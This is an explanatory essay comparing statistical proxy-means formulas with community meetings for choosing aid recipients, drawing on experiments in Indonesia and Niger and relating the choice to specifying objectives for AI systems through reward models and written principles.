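# Local knowledge versus formulas in specifying what AI systems should optimise

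## Two ways to say what a system should aim at

A system that ranks, allocates or advises needs an objective, the result that its designers build or train it to achieve. Designers can supply the objective as a formula, which computes a score from measured data by a fixed or fitted rule. They can also use participatory input, in which the judgements of people the system will affect help settle what it aims at or whom it selects. Much of the case for participatory input rests on local knowledge, which people gain from living in a place or taking part in a practice, and which a central designer does not observe. Governments in low- and middle-income countries have long faced this choice when deciding which households receive aid, and developers of AI systems now face a version of it.

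An official might have a budget for 16 equal cash payments in a neighbourhood of 54 households. The official could send surveyors to record each household's roof, motorbikes and family size, turn the answers into a score, and pay the 16 households with the lowest scores. Or the official could call a meeting, have residents rank all 54 households from richest to poorest, and pay the 16 ranked poorest. The numbers are based on *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012), which reports an Indonesian experiment that tried both procedures in subvillages that averaged 54 households and where about 30 percent of households received money.

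"Specifying an objective" here covers three separate tasks. The first is choosing the measure of welfare by which a selection counts as right or wrong, which might be consumption per person, the capacity to earn, or something broader. The second is estimating where each household stands on that measure. The third is making the decision, which requires enough authority that the list holds even when others think it mistaken. Different people can easily end up with different tasks. A resident may know better than any surveyor how little a neighbour eats and still have no say over the list. A ministry may also leave the whole decision to a village but insist on the ministry's own definition of poverty. Conning and Kevane (2002), in *Community-Based Targeting Mechanisms for Social Safety Nets*, favour something close to this last arrangement in many settings. In their version, the centre defines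 and monitors the categories of eligible people, and community agents choose within them.

### The proxy-means test

Most poor people in these countries work informally, so the state has no record of their earnings and cannot check who falls below an income limit. A proxy-means test instead predicts a household's consumption from its demographics and visible assets, such as a roof, on the assumption that assets are harder to hide from a surveyor than income. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty countries use such tests.

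Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, set out the steps. The government starts with an existing survey that records both assets and consumption, and that researchers collected with no benefits at stake, so that households had little reason to lie. It then runs a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights with which the assets best predict consumption:

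consumption = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is an observed characteristic and each b is its weight. In practice, the left-hand side is usually the logarithm of consumption per person. Next, enumerators go door to door and record the same characteristics for everyone who might qualify. The weights turn each household's answers into a score, which is its predicted consumption. Finally, the government pays every household that scores below a cut-off or, if it has fixed the number of payments in advance, pays households in order from the lowest score until the payments run out.

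Suppose the regression gives each household a score in thousands of rupiah per person per month. The score starts at 450, rises by 200 for a motorbike and 120 for brick walls, and falls by 50 for each household member. The poverty line is 320.

| Household | What the surveyor records | Score | Actual consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no motorbike, bamboo walls, 5 members | 200 | 260 |
| B | no motorbike, brick walls, 4 members | 370 | 410 |
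| C | motorbike, brick walls, 4 members | 570 | 250 |

Household C became poor last month, when its main earner fell ill. It still has the motorbike and the walls, so its score is high. The government has two payments to give, and it pays A and B but not C.

Real formulas use many more variables and still leave much unexplained. The Indonesian government used 49 indicators and a separate formula for each district, and on average the indicators accounted for 48 percent of the variation in consumption. Some of the remaining error is systematic. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle point out in *A Poor Means Test?* (2016) that an ordinary regression line passes through the means of the data, so it tends to overestimate living standards among the poorest and underestimate them among the richest. The age of the data also matters. For one widely used ten-question scorecard, they found an average gap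 of 3.9 years between the survey behind it and its release.

People also make choices about the formula that the regression does not settle. Following common practice, Brown and colleagues include a household's religion among the predictors in their basic version. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) leaves out religion, ethnicity, tribe and caste as ethically and politically doubtful, and drops total income and fertiliser use because officials would struggle to verify them. The larger choice is to use consumption as the measure of welfare. Brown and colleagues say they accept this measure in order to evaluate the method, and they do not defend it. Better statistics do not remove the need to choose a measure. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues built a proxy-means test in Bangladesh from 45 variables, using a machine-learning method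 that discards weak predictors, and the test still predicts consumption per person.

### Community targeting

In community targeting, residents or their representatives decide who is poorest and should receive aid. Under the English poor laws, each parish likewise decided which of its own members deserved relief, until the reforms of 1834.

The Indonesian meetings show the modern procedure in a simple form. A facilitator puts up a list of every household in the subvillage, and residents correct it. They then spend 15 minutes naming what distinguishes poor households from wealthy ones. The facilitator takes two name cards from a shuffled stack and asks, "Which of these two households is better off?" The cards go on a string, with one end for the poorest and the other for the richest. Residents compare the third household with the first two, and so on through the stack. Once ten or more cards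 are up, the facilitator saves time by comparing each new card with the middle one first, then with the middle card of the half it belongs in. Even the most efficient sorting needs about six comparisons to place the last of 54 cards.

At the end, the facilitator reads the ranking aloud so that residents can adjust it. The households ranked poorest then receive money, up to a quota the government set in advance. Neither the residents nor the facilitator knows the quota during the meeting, so nobody can be sure how low a friend must be ranked to receive a payment.

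Suppose such a meeting ranks the three invented households. Neighbours who know about the illness hang C's card near the poor end despite the motorbike, which corrects an estimate. Suppose also that B is a widow with three children. Everyone knows she consumes more than A, but the meeting ranks her as poorer because she has nobody else's earnings to fall back on. In her case the residents are applying a different standard. Someone who only compared the finished list with the scores could not tell which of these had happened. The Indonesian facilitators told residents that the government would not interfere with their ranking.

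Other versions divide these powers differently. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues brought together 12 to 25 residents in each neighbourhood to pick out the poorest fifth of households. In *Community Targeting at Scale*, Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues describe a national programme that Indonesia launched during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which a village committee consulted neighbourhood heads and a public meeting certified the list. Villages still chose the households, but the government set some of the criteria by requiring the committee to sort households into categories such as "poor and chronically ill" or poor with a recent loss of income.

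### Inclusion and exclusion errors

Whichever procedure produces the list, researchers check it in the same way. They compare it with a yardstick and count two kinds of mistake. An inclusion error gives aid to someone who should not receive it, and an exclusion error misses someone who should. Suppose that 16 of the 54 households are poor and that 10 of the 16 payments reach them:

| | Poor by the yardstick | Not poor by the yardstick | Total |
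|---|---|---|---|
| Receives a payment | 10 (correct) | 6 (inclusion errors) | 16 |
| Receives nothing | 6 (exclusion errors) | 32 (correct) | 38 |
| Total | 16 | 38 | 54 |

There are six errors of each kind because the number of payments equals the number of poor households. As Brown and colleagues explain, every poor household that misses out then leaves a payment for one that is not poor. Published error rates need to be compared with care because they use different denominators. Alatas and colleagues divide inclusion errors by the number of non-poor households, which gives 6 out of 38 here, or 16 percent. Brown and colleagues divide by the number of recipients, which gives 6 out of 16, or 38 percent, for the same list.

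When the number of payments can vary, moving the cut-off trades one type of error for the other. In the three-household example, only A receives money at a cut-off of 320, so C is an exclusion error and there are no inclusion errors. Raising the cut-off to 400 adds B, an inclusion error, and still misses C. At 600 all three households receive money, which removes the exclusion error but leaves B as an inclusion error, and a fixed budget must be split among three households.

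Which cut-off is best depends on welfare weights, that is, on how much a benefit to one kind of person counts relative to the same benefit to another. Hanna and Olken make the dependence explicit by adding up welfare across households as

U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

where yᵢ is a household's income per person, bᵢ the benefit per person, and ρ a number that the analyst picks. Compare two households, one with half the other's income. With ρ = 3, the value Hanna and Olken use for their main results, a small extra payment counts eight times as much for the poorer one. With ρ close to 1 it counts only about twice as much. Survey data on roofs and motorbikes cannot settle the value of ρ.

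### The same choice in AI systems

The simplest AI counterpart of a poverty score is a score that a developer writes by hand, such as a ranking rule that adds points for clicks and subtracts them for complaints. This works badly when nobody can write down what a good result looks like, as with an answer to an open question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method in its title to such problems. In this method, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

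The usual reward model gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer i to answer j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as logistic regression on score differences. Because only differences enter the equation, adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score on its own has no meaning. The string in the village meeting has a similar limit, since it shows who is poorer than whom but not whether anyone on it is poor.

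A reward model therefore combines both routes. Developers fit a formula to human comparisons, which take much the same form as the facilitator's question, and apply it to answers no person has seen. The people who compare the answers are typically workers following instructions, and the method does not require them to be the people the system will affect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats their choices as judgements made under time pressure and in a particular culture, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now also use the result of the check as a training score.

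Developers can also specify a system's aims through written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, people write a list of principles and an AI model judges which of two answers fits them better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that these judgements become the score for training. The developer's principles thus replace part of the human labelling, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this substitution to choosing what information to collect when designing markets and other mechanisms. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) comes even closer to a formula by turning the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models, along with other sources, into rubric items with explicit weights that a developer can adjust.

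So formulas and participation differ in degree. Officials choose the predictors in a proxy-means test, and even the village meeting ends with a quota that the government calculated elsewhere. A more useful question is what people's judgements are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own views to new examples, supplying evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and having some authority to determine how the system behaves. The role matters when designers disagree with the annotators. If annotators only extend the designers' views, the designers can overrule them freely. If they supply evidence, the designers should weigh it. If they have authority, their judgement is a reason to act whether or not it persuades anyone.

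Projects that call themselves participatory often do not share authority with participants. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not give them power over the main design decisions. It is also an open question whether public consultations on how language models should behave share authority with the people consulted.

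### Why poverty programmes are a useful test

Comparing existing programmes makes it hard to tell which route works better. Governments often choose community targeting where the state is weak, as Alatas and colleagues note, and a proxy-means test would also have done worse than usual in those places. In the Indonesian experiment, researchers removed this problem by randomly assigning 640 subvillages to use a formula, a meeting or a hybrid in which both affect the outcome. The payment in that experiment was about $3. Sumarto and colleagues report a second randomised comparison, in which each selected family received almost $1,000 over six years.

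These studies also have a measure of the outcome that comes from neither procedure. Before the first experiment began, an independent company surveyed household consumption, using interviewers who did not know about the experiment. Developers of AI systems seldom have anything comparable, since no survey records the right answer to an open question. In the Indonesian survey, people also ranked other households in their subvillage and placed themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest, which let the researchers judge each list by the residents' standards as well as the government's.

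## Whether neighbours or formulas identify the poor more accurately

Two long-standing arguments lead to opposite predictions about whether neighbours or formulas will find more of the poor. One, from economics, is about who holds the relevant facts, and the other, from psychology, is about how well people combine the facts they have.

### Dispersed knowledge and statistical prediction

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning on the ground that no planner could gather the facts that good decisions depend on. Much of what matters is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and almost everyone has some of it that nobody else has. A central authority has to work from statistics, which, Hayek noted, lump together things that differ in location or quality, even when those differences matter to the decision. Circumstances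 also change quickly. Hayek concluded that the people who know the circumstances should make the ultimate decisions.

A proxy-means test lumps households together in this way, giving the same score to any two with the same recorded characteristics. But Hayek's argument carries over to a village meeting only if neighbours know things about one another that a surveyor would not record, those things bear on who is poor, and the neighbours use what they know. Residents at a ranking meeting judge other people's affairs and aren't paid for an accurate list, whereas people in a market act mostly on knowledge of their own affairs and profit from getting it right.

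The case for the formula goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success in training, parole violation and recovery from mental illness. In nearly all the studies, the rule did at least as well as the professionals. In a meta-analysis of 136 studies, Grove and colleagues (2000) found that statistical rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and that professionals did substantially better in only a small minority of cases.

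The usual explanation is that a rule gives each fact the same weight every time, while people are swayed by a vivid detail, by tiredness or by the case they have just seen. This argument assumes that there is a definite outcome someone can later measure, and that new cases resemble the cases used to set the rule's weights. Meehl also allowed for an exception. A formula may correctly predict that a certain man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. However, people who are free to overrule a formula tend to see such exceptions too often.

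Both arguments can be right, since one is about information and the other about how people combine it. A meeting will identify the poor more accurately than a formula if neighbours gain more accuracy from knowing things the formula doesn't count, beyond assets such as a roof or a motorbike, than they lose by weighing what they know unevenly. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurement.

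### The Indonesian experiment

Alatas and colleagues randomly assigned 640 subvillages to one of three methods, with 209 using the formula, 214 community meetings and 217 the hybrid. Beforehand, interviewers had recorded the consumption of the subvillage head's household and eight randomly chosen households in each subvillage, 5,756 households in all. The researchers set the poverty line at about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. Their error rate is the share of all households that were wrongly included or excluded.

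The formula misclassified 30 percent of households and the meetings about 33 percent. Choosing recipients at random would have misclassified about 44 percent, since 30 percent of households received money and about 35 percent of the sample was poor. Both methods were clearly better than chance but not very accurate. Even the formula missed 52 percent of poor households, which is less surprising given that it explained only about half of the variation in consumption (its average R-squared was 0.48).

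The gap of three points is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, so it could still be partly or wholly luck. It was also uneven. The researchers split the poor and the non-poor into halves and looked at each group separately:

| Group | Misclassified by the formula | Change under community targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Richer half of the non-poor | 13% | +2.8 points |
| Poorer half of the non-poor | 23% | +6.7 points |
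| Less poor half of the poor | 55% | +4.9 points |
| Poorest half of the poor | 48% | −1.3 points |
| All households | 30% | +3.1 points |

Of the estimates for the four groups, only the 6.7-point increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. The meetings' extra mistakes were mostly payments to households a little above the line. Among the very poor, the estimate slightly favours the meetings, but its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is three times as large as the estimate, so the experiment does not show that either procedure did better in that group.

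Mistakes near the line do limited harm. Recipients chosen by the formula consumed an average of 366,000 rupiah per person per month, and those chosen by the meetings consumed about 10,000 more, a difference well within the margin of error. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a larger programme that paid each selected household 100,000 rupiah a month. The formula would have cut the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 percent, and the meetings to 32.0 percent. The meetings came out slightly ahead with a lower line that counted only the very poor, but none of these differences was significant.

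The design held the formula back by fixing the number of payments in each subvillage in advance for every procedure. The researchers did this to keep the comparison even, because a string of name cards ranks households only within a subvillage and cannot show whether one subvillage is poorer than another. A formula estimates absolute consumption, so a government could also use it to move payments towards poorer places. The researchers calculate that allowing this would have increased the formula's advantage in selecting the poor to six points.

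The experiment also indirectly tests Hayek's premise. If meetings work because neighbours know one another, they should work better where many households are related and worse in towns. Alatas and colleagues recorded both predictions before looking at the data. Meetings had slightly lower overall error rates where more households were related, but also in towns, and neither difference was significant.

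### Fatigue in the meetings

Those on Meehl's side of the argument would expect people to apply their knowledge unevenly. The Indonesian researchers designed their study to detect this by having the name cards shuffled, so that households came up in random order. The average meeting took 1.68 hours, and ranking 75 households would take at least 363 comparisons.

In the community meetings, the first household considered was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last. Most of the loss in accuracy came early, as errors rose sharply over roughly the first fifth of households. The meetings were slightly more accurate than the formula at the start and clearly less accurate by the end. Many of the late mistakes favoured the better off, since households considered last were nearly five percentage points more likely to receive money than those considered first.

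If errors rose evenly by 5.6 points from the first card to the last, the average error rate would be 2.8 points higher than the rate for the first card, which is nearly all of the gap between the meetings and the formula. This would suggest that residents knew enough to match the formula but made more mistakes as the task grew tedious. The evidence is not strong, however, because a slope this steep would appear by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.11), and the hybrid meetings, which used the same cards and string, showed no such rise in errors.

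Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, also randomised the order of the cards, in an experiment in Niger. Their results were in the same direction but weaker. Inclusion errors were about five points lower among the first 50 households than among later ones, a difference just short of significance. The two estimates are imprecise, but they have the same sign, so it is reasonable to suspect that fatigue reduces accuracy. Holding shorter meetings or dividing the households among several groups would be an easy remedy.

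### Larger payments and a national programme

A payment of $3 gives residents little reason to distort a ranking, and trained facilitators kept order at the meetings in the first experiment. Sumarto and colleagues examined what happened when each of these conditions changed.

In 2010 and 2011, the government expanded a programme that paid families almost $1,000 over six years. It randomly assigned 200 villages to a proxy-means test and 100 to community targeting. Residents considered more than 120,000 households for about 6,300 places. Unlike in the first experiment, officials began each meeting by showing residents a list, drawn up by formula, that filled about three quarters of the village's places. Residents then suggested other names, ranked the households, and could add people to the list or remove them. Any success of community targeting in these villages is therefore partly due to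 the formula.

The second expansion came in 2020, when the government let villages spend part of their annual grants on cash for households that the pandemic had hurt. More than 8 million of about 37 million eligible households received payments. Village leaders ran the process without outside facilitators.

Sumarto and colleagues compared programmes of such different sizes by estimating how the odds of receiving aid fall as consumption rises among households in the same village. If β is the model's coefficient on the logarithm of consumption, doubling consumption multiplies the odds by 2^β. In the first experiment β was −1.287, and 2^−1.287 is 0.41, so a household with twice the consumption of another had 59 percent lower odds of receiving aid. If the poorer household had a 30 percent chance of aid, the other would have about a 15 percent chance.

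| Programme | Fall in the odds of aid when consumption doubles | Extra consumption of recipients, compared with a simulated formula's choices |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 59% | about 6% |
| Payments worth almost $1,000 | 68% | about 10% |
| National programme alone | 38% | about 13% |
| National programme plus existing aid | 56% | about 5% |

The meetings still favoured the poor when the stakes were higher. The link between poverty and selection was weaker in the national programme, but its rules excluded anyone who already received government aid, which removed many of the poorest households before the village meetings began. When Sumarto and colleagues looked at who received help of any kind, the link was about as strong as in the first experiment.

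The last column of the table needs more caution because its formula is simulated. The researchers calculated whom a formula would have chosen using asset data from the same household survey that measured consumption. A real government collects its asset data at a different time and on a much larger scale, with more mistakes, so they describe the simulated result for the national programme as an upper bound on what a formula could achieve. The two experiments used real formulas, and the community's recipients consumed only about 3 and 4 percent more than the formula's, with neither difference distinguishable from zero. Much of the formula's advantage in the last column thus depends on fresher and cleaner data than governments usually have.

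Timing also affects the national comparison. The survey recorded consumption in March 2020, and the programme began in April. A family that lost its income that spring and then received aid would appear in the data as a better-off household that the village wrongly chose, even though the government created the programme partly for such families.

### Niger

The experiment in Niger favoured the formula more clearly. It was part of a national programme that paid poor households about $20 a month for two years. Premand and Schnitzer randomly assigned 318 villages to a proxy-means test, to community targeting, or to a second formula that predicted which households would run short of food.

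Niger's community procedure was more elaborate than Indonesia's. Each village assembly chose three committees of five people: one of local leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one of a mix of other residents. Each committee separately ranked the households by placing their cards on a long board, according to how well each household could meet its needs over the whole year. The programme then averaged the three rankings, dropping any rank far from the other two.

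Households that the proxy-means test selected consumed 15 percent less per person than those that the committees selected, and their poverty rate was eight percentage points higher. The published version of the study, *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2021), reports slightly smaller gaps of 10 to 13 percent between the proxy-means test and the two other methods. It also found that the payments improved some measures of welfare more in the villages that used the proxy-means test. That finding comes from surveys conducted after the programme began, whereas the Indonesian estimates of the effect on poverty came from a simulation.

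How accurate the committees appear depends on who counts as poor. By the national poverty line, 14 percent of the households they chose were not poor, compared with 6 percent for the proxy-means test. Paying every household would have given a figure of 15 percent, so by this measure the committees did barely better than no selection at all. But 85 percent of the sample was poor by that line, and the programme could pay only 43 percent. If only the poorest 43 percent count as deserving, the committees were nearly as accurate as the test. They sent 42 percent of payments to the wrong households, compared with 39 percent for the test and 57 percent for paying everyone.

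The Niger study also measured how well people knew their neighbours. On average, 73 percent of the other households in the village sample said they knew a given household. When a committee worked alone, it was more likely to leave out poor households that were less familiar, by an estimated 32 to 38 percent. Averaging the three rankings removed this disadvantage. Local knowledge in these villages was thus incomplete and divided among groups, much as Hayek's argument would suggest, and a simple arithmetic rule of the kind Meehl recommended combined it.

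In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues also found that proxy-means tests were the most accurate of the methods they compared. Formulas seem to identify households with low consumption more accurately than neighbours do, though the advantage ranges from barely detectable in Indonesia to substantial in Niger.

### Whether neighbours notice recent misfortune

Neighbours should notice recent misfortunes that a formula misses, which is the best reason to expect them to identify the poor more accurately. If they do not notice them, the argument for local knowledge is much weaker.

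In *How much do our neighbors really know?*, Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2025) tested whether residents' information in Central Java reflects temporary shocks better than it reflects lasting wealth, and found little evidence that it does. According to Trachtman's earlier account of the study, *Are our neighbors really that nosy?*, the researchers visited 300 randomly chosen families in ten farming communities of 50 to 70 households. Local knowledge ought to have been good there, because nearly everyone belonged to some community organisation, and when the researchers named 20 random families, people said they knew an average of 13 very well.

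Each participant ranked the same ten families several times. In one task, participants ranked them from poorest to richest by whatever standard seemed right, and some of the families ranked poorest received a dollar. In the others, they ranked them by food spending per person, need for additional money, or assets, and earned more the closer their ranking came to one the researchers had calculated from the families' own survey answers. This payment gave participants a reason to use what they knew, which a village meeting does not.

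The rankings matched the survey poorly, though they did better for assets than for food spending or need, the two measures that a recent shock would affect. When the researchers asked people whether three other families had suffered a recent setback, people said they did not know in 43 percent of cases, and the answers they did give were no more accurate than guessing. People relied mainly on wealth when deciding who should receive the dollar. The correlation between their rankings of the poor and their rankings by assets was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

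These results suggest another explanation for Alatas and colleagues' finding, from the Indonesian experiment, that neighbours' rankings contain some information about consumption that the formula lacks. Among households with the same formula score, moving up one percentile in actual consumption went with a rise of 0.13 percentiles in the neighbours' ranking. The rise was still 0.09 percentiles when the researchers controlled for every indicator in the formula separately. Part of this extra information may be about land rather than recent events. The participants in Trachtman's study mostly justified their choices by differences in land, and the Indonesian formula's indicators covered the house, household goods and livestock but not farmland. Land is a lasting difference that a surveyor could record by asking one more question, so this sort of local knowledge gives a government a reason to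 improve its survey, but much less reason to hand the decision to neighbours.

The Javanese study is a limited test of meetings because its participants answered alone, while a meeting needs only one person who knows that a neighbour is ill and says so. The three committees in Niger show that pooling knowledge can make up for gaps in what each group knows. Survey answers about a week's food are also noisier than answers about land, and noise lowers the correlation even for someone whose judgement is perfect. The results on specific setbacks are harder to attribute to noise, although families may not have told the interviewers everything.

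Niger provides a little evidence on the other side. Premand and Schnitzer counted the droughts, floods, pests, illnesses, deaths and other shocks that each household reported over the previous year. When that count rose by one standard deviation, a household's chance of being wrongly left out rose by five percentage points more in villages that used the proxy-means test than in villages that used committees. Hayek's argument predicts a difference in this direction. But the effect is modest, and it relies on households' own reports, which may be exaggerated and partly depend on how well a family could cope. The committees also still did worse overall.

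### Consumption as the yardstick

In all the comparisons so far, researchers judge a list by how much its households consume. The formula is designed to predict consumption, so they are scoring both procedures on the formula's own target. Meehl's argument applies fully here because someone has already decided what counts as the right answer.

Indonesian facilitators asked residents which of two households was "better off", and those in Niger asked about the capacity to meet basic needs. Neither group told residents to rank their neighbours by consumption per person, so the error rate cannot show whether residents misjudged consumption or deliberately used another criterion. Trachtman and colleagues told participants exactly which measure to use, and the participants still did badly. This study is therefore better evidence of what neighbours do not know than any comparison of finished lists.

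People who agree to measure poverty by consumption still have to decide how to adjust for household size. Suppose a household of eight consumes 2,400 units a month and a household of two consumes 700. Per person, the large household is poorer, with 300 against 350. But eight people can share a kitchen and a roof, so a common adjustment divides consumption by the square root of household size instead. The large household then scores about 849 and the small one about 495, which makes the small one much poorer. A community meeting that ranks the small household as poorer is therefore wrong only under the per-person measure. In Niger, the proxy-means test's advantage shrank somewhat but did not disappear when Premand and Schnitzer adjusted for household size and composition.

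The result changes further under other measures. Premand and Schnitzer compared the selected households on food security, assets, livestock, income and the nutrition of young children, and found no consistent difference between the committees and the proxy-means test. In *Targeting for Social Safety Nets*, Schnitzer and Stoeffler (2021) studied nine programmes in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara that includes Niger. They found that most of the formulas and most of the community procedures were no better than random selection at identifying households short of food. In Indonesia, when Alatas and colleagues used residents' private rankings of one another as the measure, the meetings were much more accurate than the formula.

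## When a community is pursuing a different goal from the formula

The meetings may have matched residents' private rankings more closely than the formula did for several reasons. When residents rank a widow as poorer than a neighbour who consumes less, they may be wrong about what she consumes, or they may think that having no second earner makes her worse off than her spending suggests. They may also overstate the neighbour's wealth to keep the money from a family of another religion.

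An economist who checks the residents' list against consumption counts the same error whether it comes from ignorance, prejudice or a different view of what poverty is, but the remedies differ. Better information can correct ignorance, and a rule can stop residents from acting on prejudice. If residents have a different view of poverty, more data will not help, and the government has to decide whose view the programme should follow.

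### Telling ignorance, prejudice and values apart

People who merely lack the facts should change their rankings when they learn them. Their guesses should also reveal no more about consumption than an outsider could work out from the house and the motorbike. People with a different standard will still disagree with the formula once they have the facts, and the households they rank may well see their own lives in a similar way. Prejudiced people should penalise households for traits that have no bearing on need, and the penalty should vary with who does the ranking. None of these signs is conclusive, because a whole village can share a prejudice or a false belief.

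Alatas and colleagues could check several of them. Before anyone in the villages had heard of the programme, residents had confidentially ranked one another and placed themselves on the six-step ladder, and the subvillage head had ranked the same households. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each procedure's list and each of these rankings, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

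| Ordering | Match with the formula's list | Match with the meetings' list |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.451 | 0.386 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.506 | 0.752 |
| Subvillage head's private ranking | 0.456 | 0.704 |
| People's own place on the ladder | 0.343 | 0.445 |

The meetings' list was 0.065 further from consumption and 0.246 closer to what neighbours thought in private. The second result is partly circular, because mostly the same people answered nearly the same question twice. But it does show that the list reflected residents' private opinions fairly faithfully, which would not have happened if a few outspoken people had decided the order. The rise of 0.102 in the last row is less circular, because in that row each household judged only itself.

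In the study's appendix, Alatas and colleagues report that consumption, as the survey measured it, had a correlation of only 0.376 with neighbours' private rankings and 0.264 with people's own place on the ladder, both lower than the formula's. A formula that reproduced the consumption survey perfectly would therefore probably agree with residents less than the crude formula did. Some of this is noise, since people remember their spending imperfectly and a score built from assets smooths out those errors. But it also fits what Trachtman and colleagues found in Central Java, where people's rankings of the poor almost duplicated their rankings by assets. Residents seem to use "poor" to mean lacking lasting resources more than spending little this month.

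### How far ignorance explains the gap

Alatas and colleagues conclude that a lack of information was not the main reason the lists differed. They note that neighbours' rankings carried some information about consumption that the formula lacked. They also compared the private rankings with the formula's own indicators. At the same level of consumption, neighbours placed a household with a car or truck about 12 percentiles higher, one with a motorbike 8 higher and one with a refrigerator 7 higher. Nearly all the indicators had plausible effects of this kind, so the researchers infer that residents knew most of what the formula used but combined it differently.

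The researchers admit that this does not prove the point. A direct test would have asked people to fill in the formula's questionnaire about their neighbours, but the researchers decided against it because households might have felt they were informing on each other. The Javanese experiment came closer. It paid participants to rank families specifically by food spending, and they still did badly. So people, at least in those villages, did not know their neighbours' consumption well, and some of the meetings' departures from the formula must come from that ignorance. It remains to be seen whether the departures follow a pattern that ignorance cannot explain.

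### What residents counted besides consumption

To look for such a pattern, the researchers ran a regression that predicts a household's place in the private rankings, from 0 for the poorest in the village to 1 for the richest. It includes consumption per person, so each of the other weights shows how neighbours rank two households that consume the same amount. Three of the weights are enough for an example:

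rank = 0.176 × ln(consumption per person) + 0.164 × ln(household size) − 0.104 × (widow) + …

Doubling consumption per person raises a household's rank by 0.176 × ln 2, or about 12 percentiles. Widowhood lowers it by about 10 percentiles. A widow's household that consumes 500,000 rupiah per person ranks the same as an otherwise identical household that consumes about 277,000, because e^(−0.104/0.176) is 0.55. Survey noise weakens the measured effect of consumption, so the true gap between these two amounts is probably smaller.

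Doubling the size of a household while keeping consumption per person the same raises its rank by 0.164 × ln 2, or about 11 percentiles. If C is a household's total consumption and n the number of people in it, the first two terms can be rewritten as

0.176 × ln(C/n) + 0.164 × ln n = 0.176 × ln C − 0.012 × ln n

Neighbours ranked households almost entirely by total consumption, with little adjustment for the number of people. This implies that they saw far larger savings from living together than the square-root adjustment allows. They did make an allowance for children. If a couple has two children and consumption per person stays the same, the household rises 11 percentiles because it is larger and falls 6 because half its members are now children, a net rise of about 5.

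Converting these numbers into welfare weights requires choosing ρ, the number in Hanna and Olken's formula that sets how quickly an extra payment loses value as people grow richer. Suppose neighbours think of the widow as living on 0.55 of her actual consumption. An extra rupiah for her household then counts 1.8 times as much as one for an ordinary household with the same consumption if ρ is 1, and nearly six times as much if ρ is 3. An extra rupiah per person in the larger household counts about half as much as in a household half the size if ρ is 1, and about a seventh as much if ρ is 3.

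The widow's discount seems to arise because residents think widows are worse off than others who consume the same, not because they think widows are equally well off but have a stronger claim to help. Facilitators asked who was better off, not who should be paid. Widowhood also lowered a household's rank by 10.4 percentiles in the private survey, when no money was on offer, and by 10.8 in the meetings, when residents knew that the lowest-ranked households would receive cash. If residents had wanted to steer money to widows whom they did not consider poor, the discount should have been noticeably larger in the meetings.

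### Whether these weights reflect values

Weights like these can also appear when nobody holds an unusual view of poverty. Among households with the same actual consumption, the formula's list placed those whose head had at most a primary education 11 percentiles lower than the rest, though no official had decided to favour them. Education predicts consumption on average, so the formula gave it weight and underestimated the consumption of people with little schooling who were doing better than average. A neighbour who guesses at consumption from visible clues will make the same mistake, and neighbours did place such households about 3 percentiles lower. Alatas and colleagues suggest that neighbours may have been judging the ability to earn, since an educated person who earns little could do better, but they acknowledge that education may just have been an easy clue. They add that this second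 explanation requires neighbours to have given the clue too much weight. That requirement is doubtful, because the formula's weights came from a regression designed to predict consumption well and still produced an 11-percentile gap.

The ranking of widows is better evidence of neighbours' values. The formula took account of the household head's sex and marital status, and its list did not rank widows lower than other people with the same consumption. Neighbours ranked widows 10 percentiles lower, which they would not have done if they were guessing well from averages. Either neighbours thought widowhood was a hardship in itself, or they wrongly believed that widows consume less than they do. Widows, however, put themselves only about 1 percentile lower on the ladder than other people with the same consumption. If they had shared their neighbours' view, the drop would have been about 5 percentiles,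 since people's ratings of themselves respond only about half as strongly to consumption as neighbours' rankings do.

The evidence on household size is the strongest. Neighbours ranked large households higher than their consumption per person would suggest, and people in those households ranked themselves higher by nearly the same proportion. They know how much they eat and how many people they share it with, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

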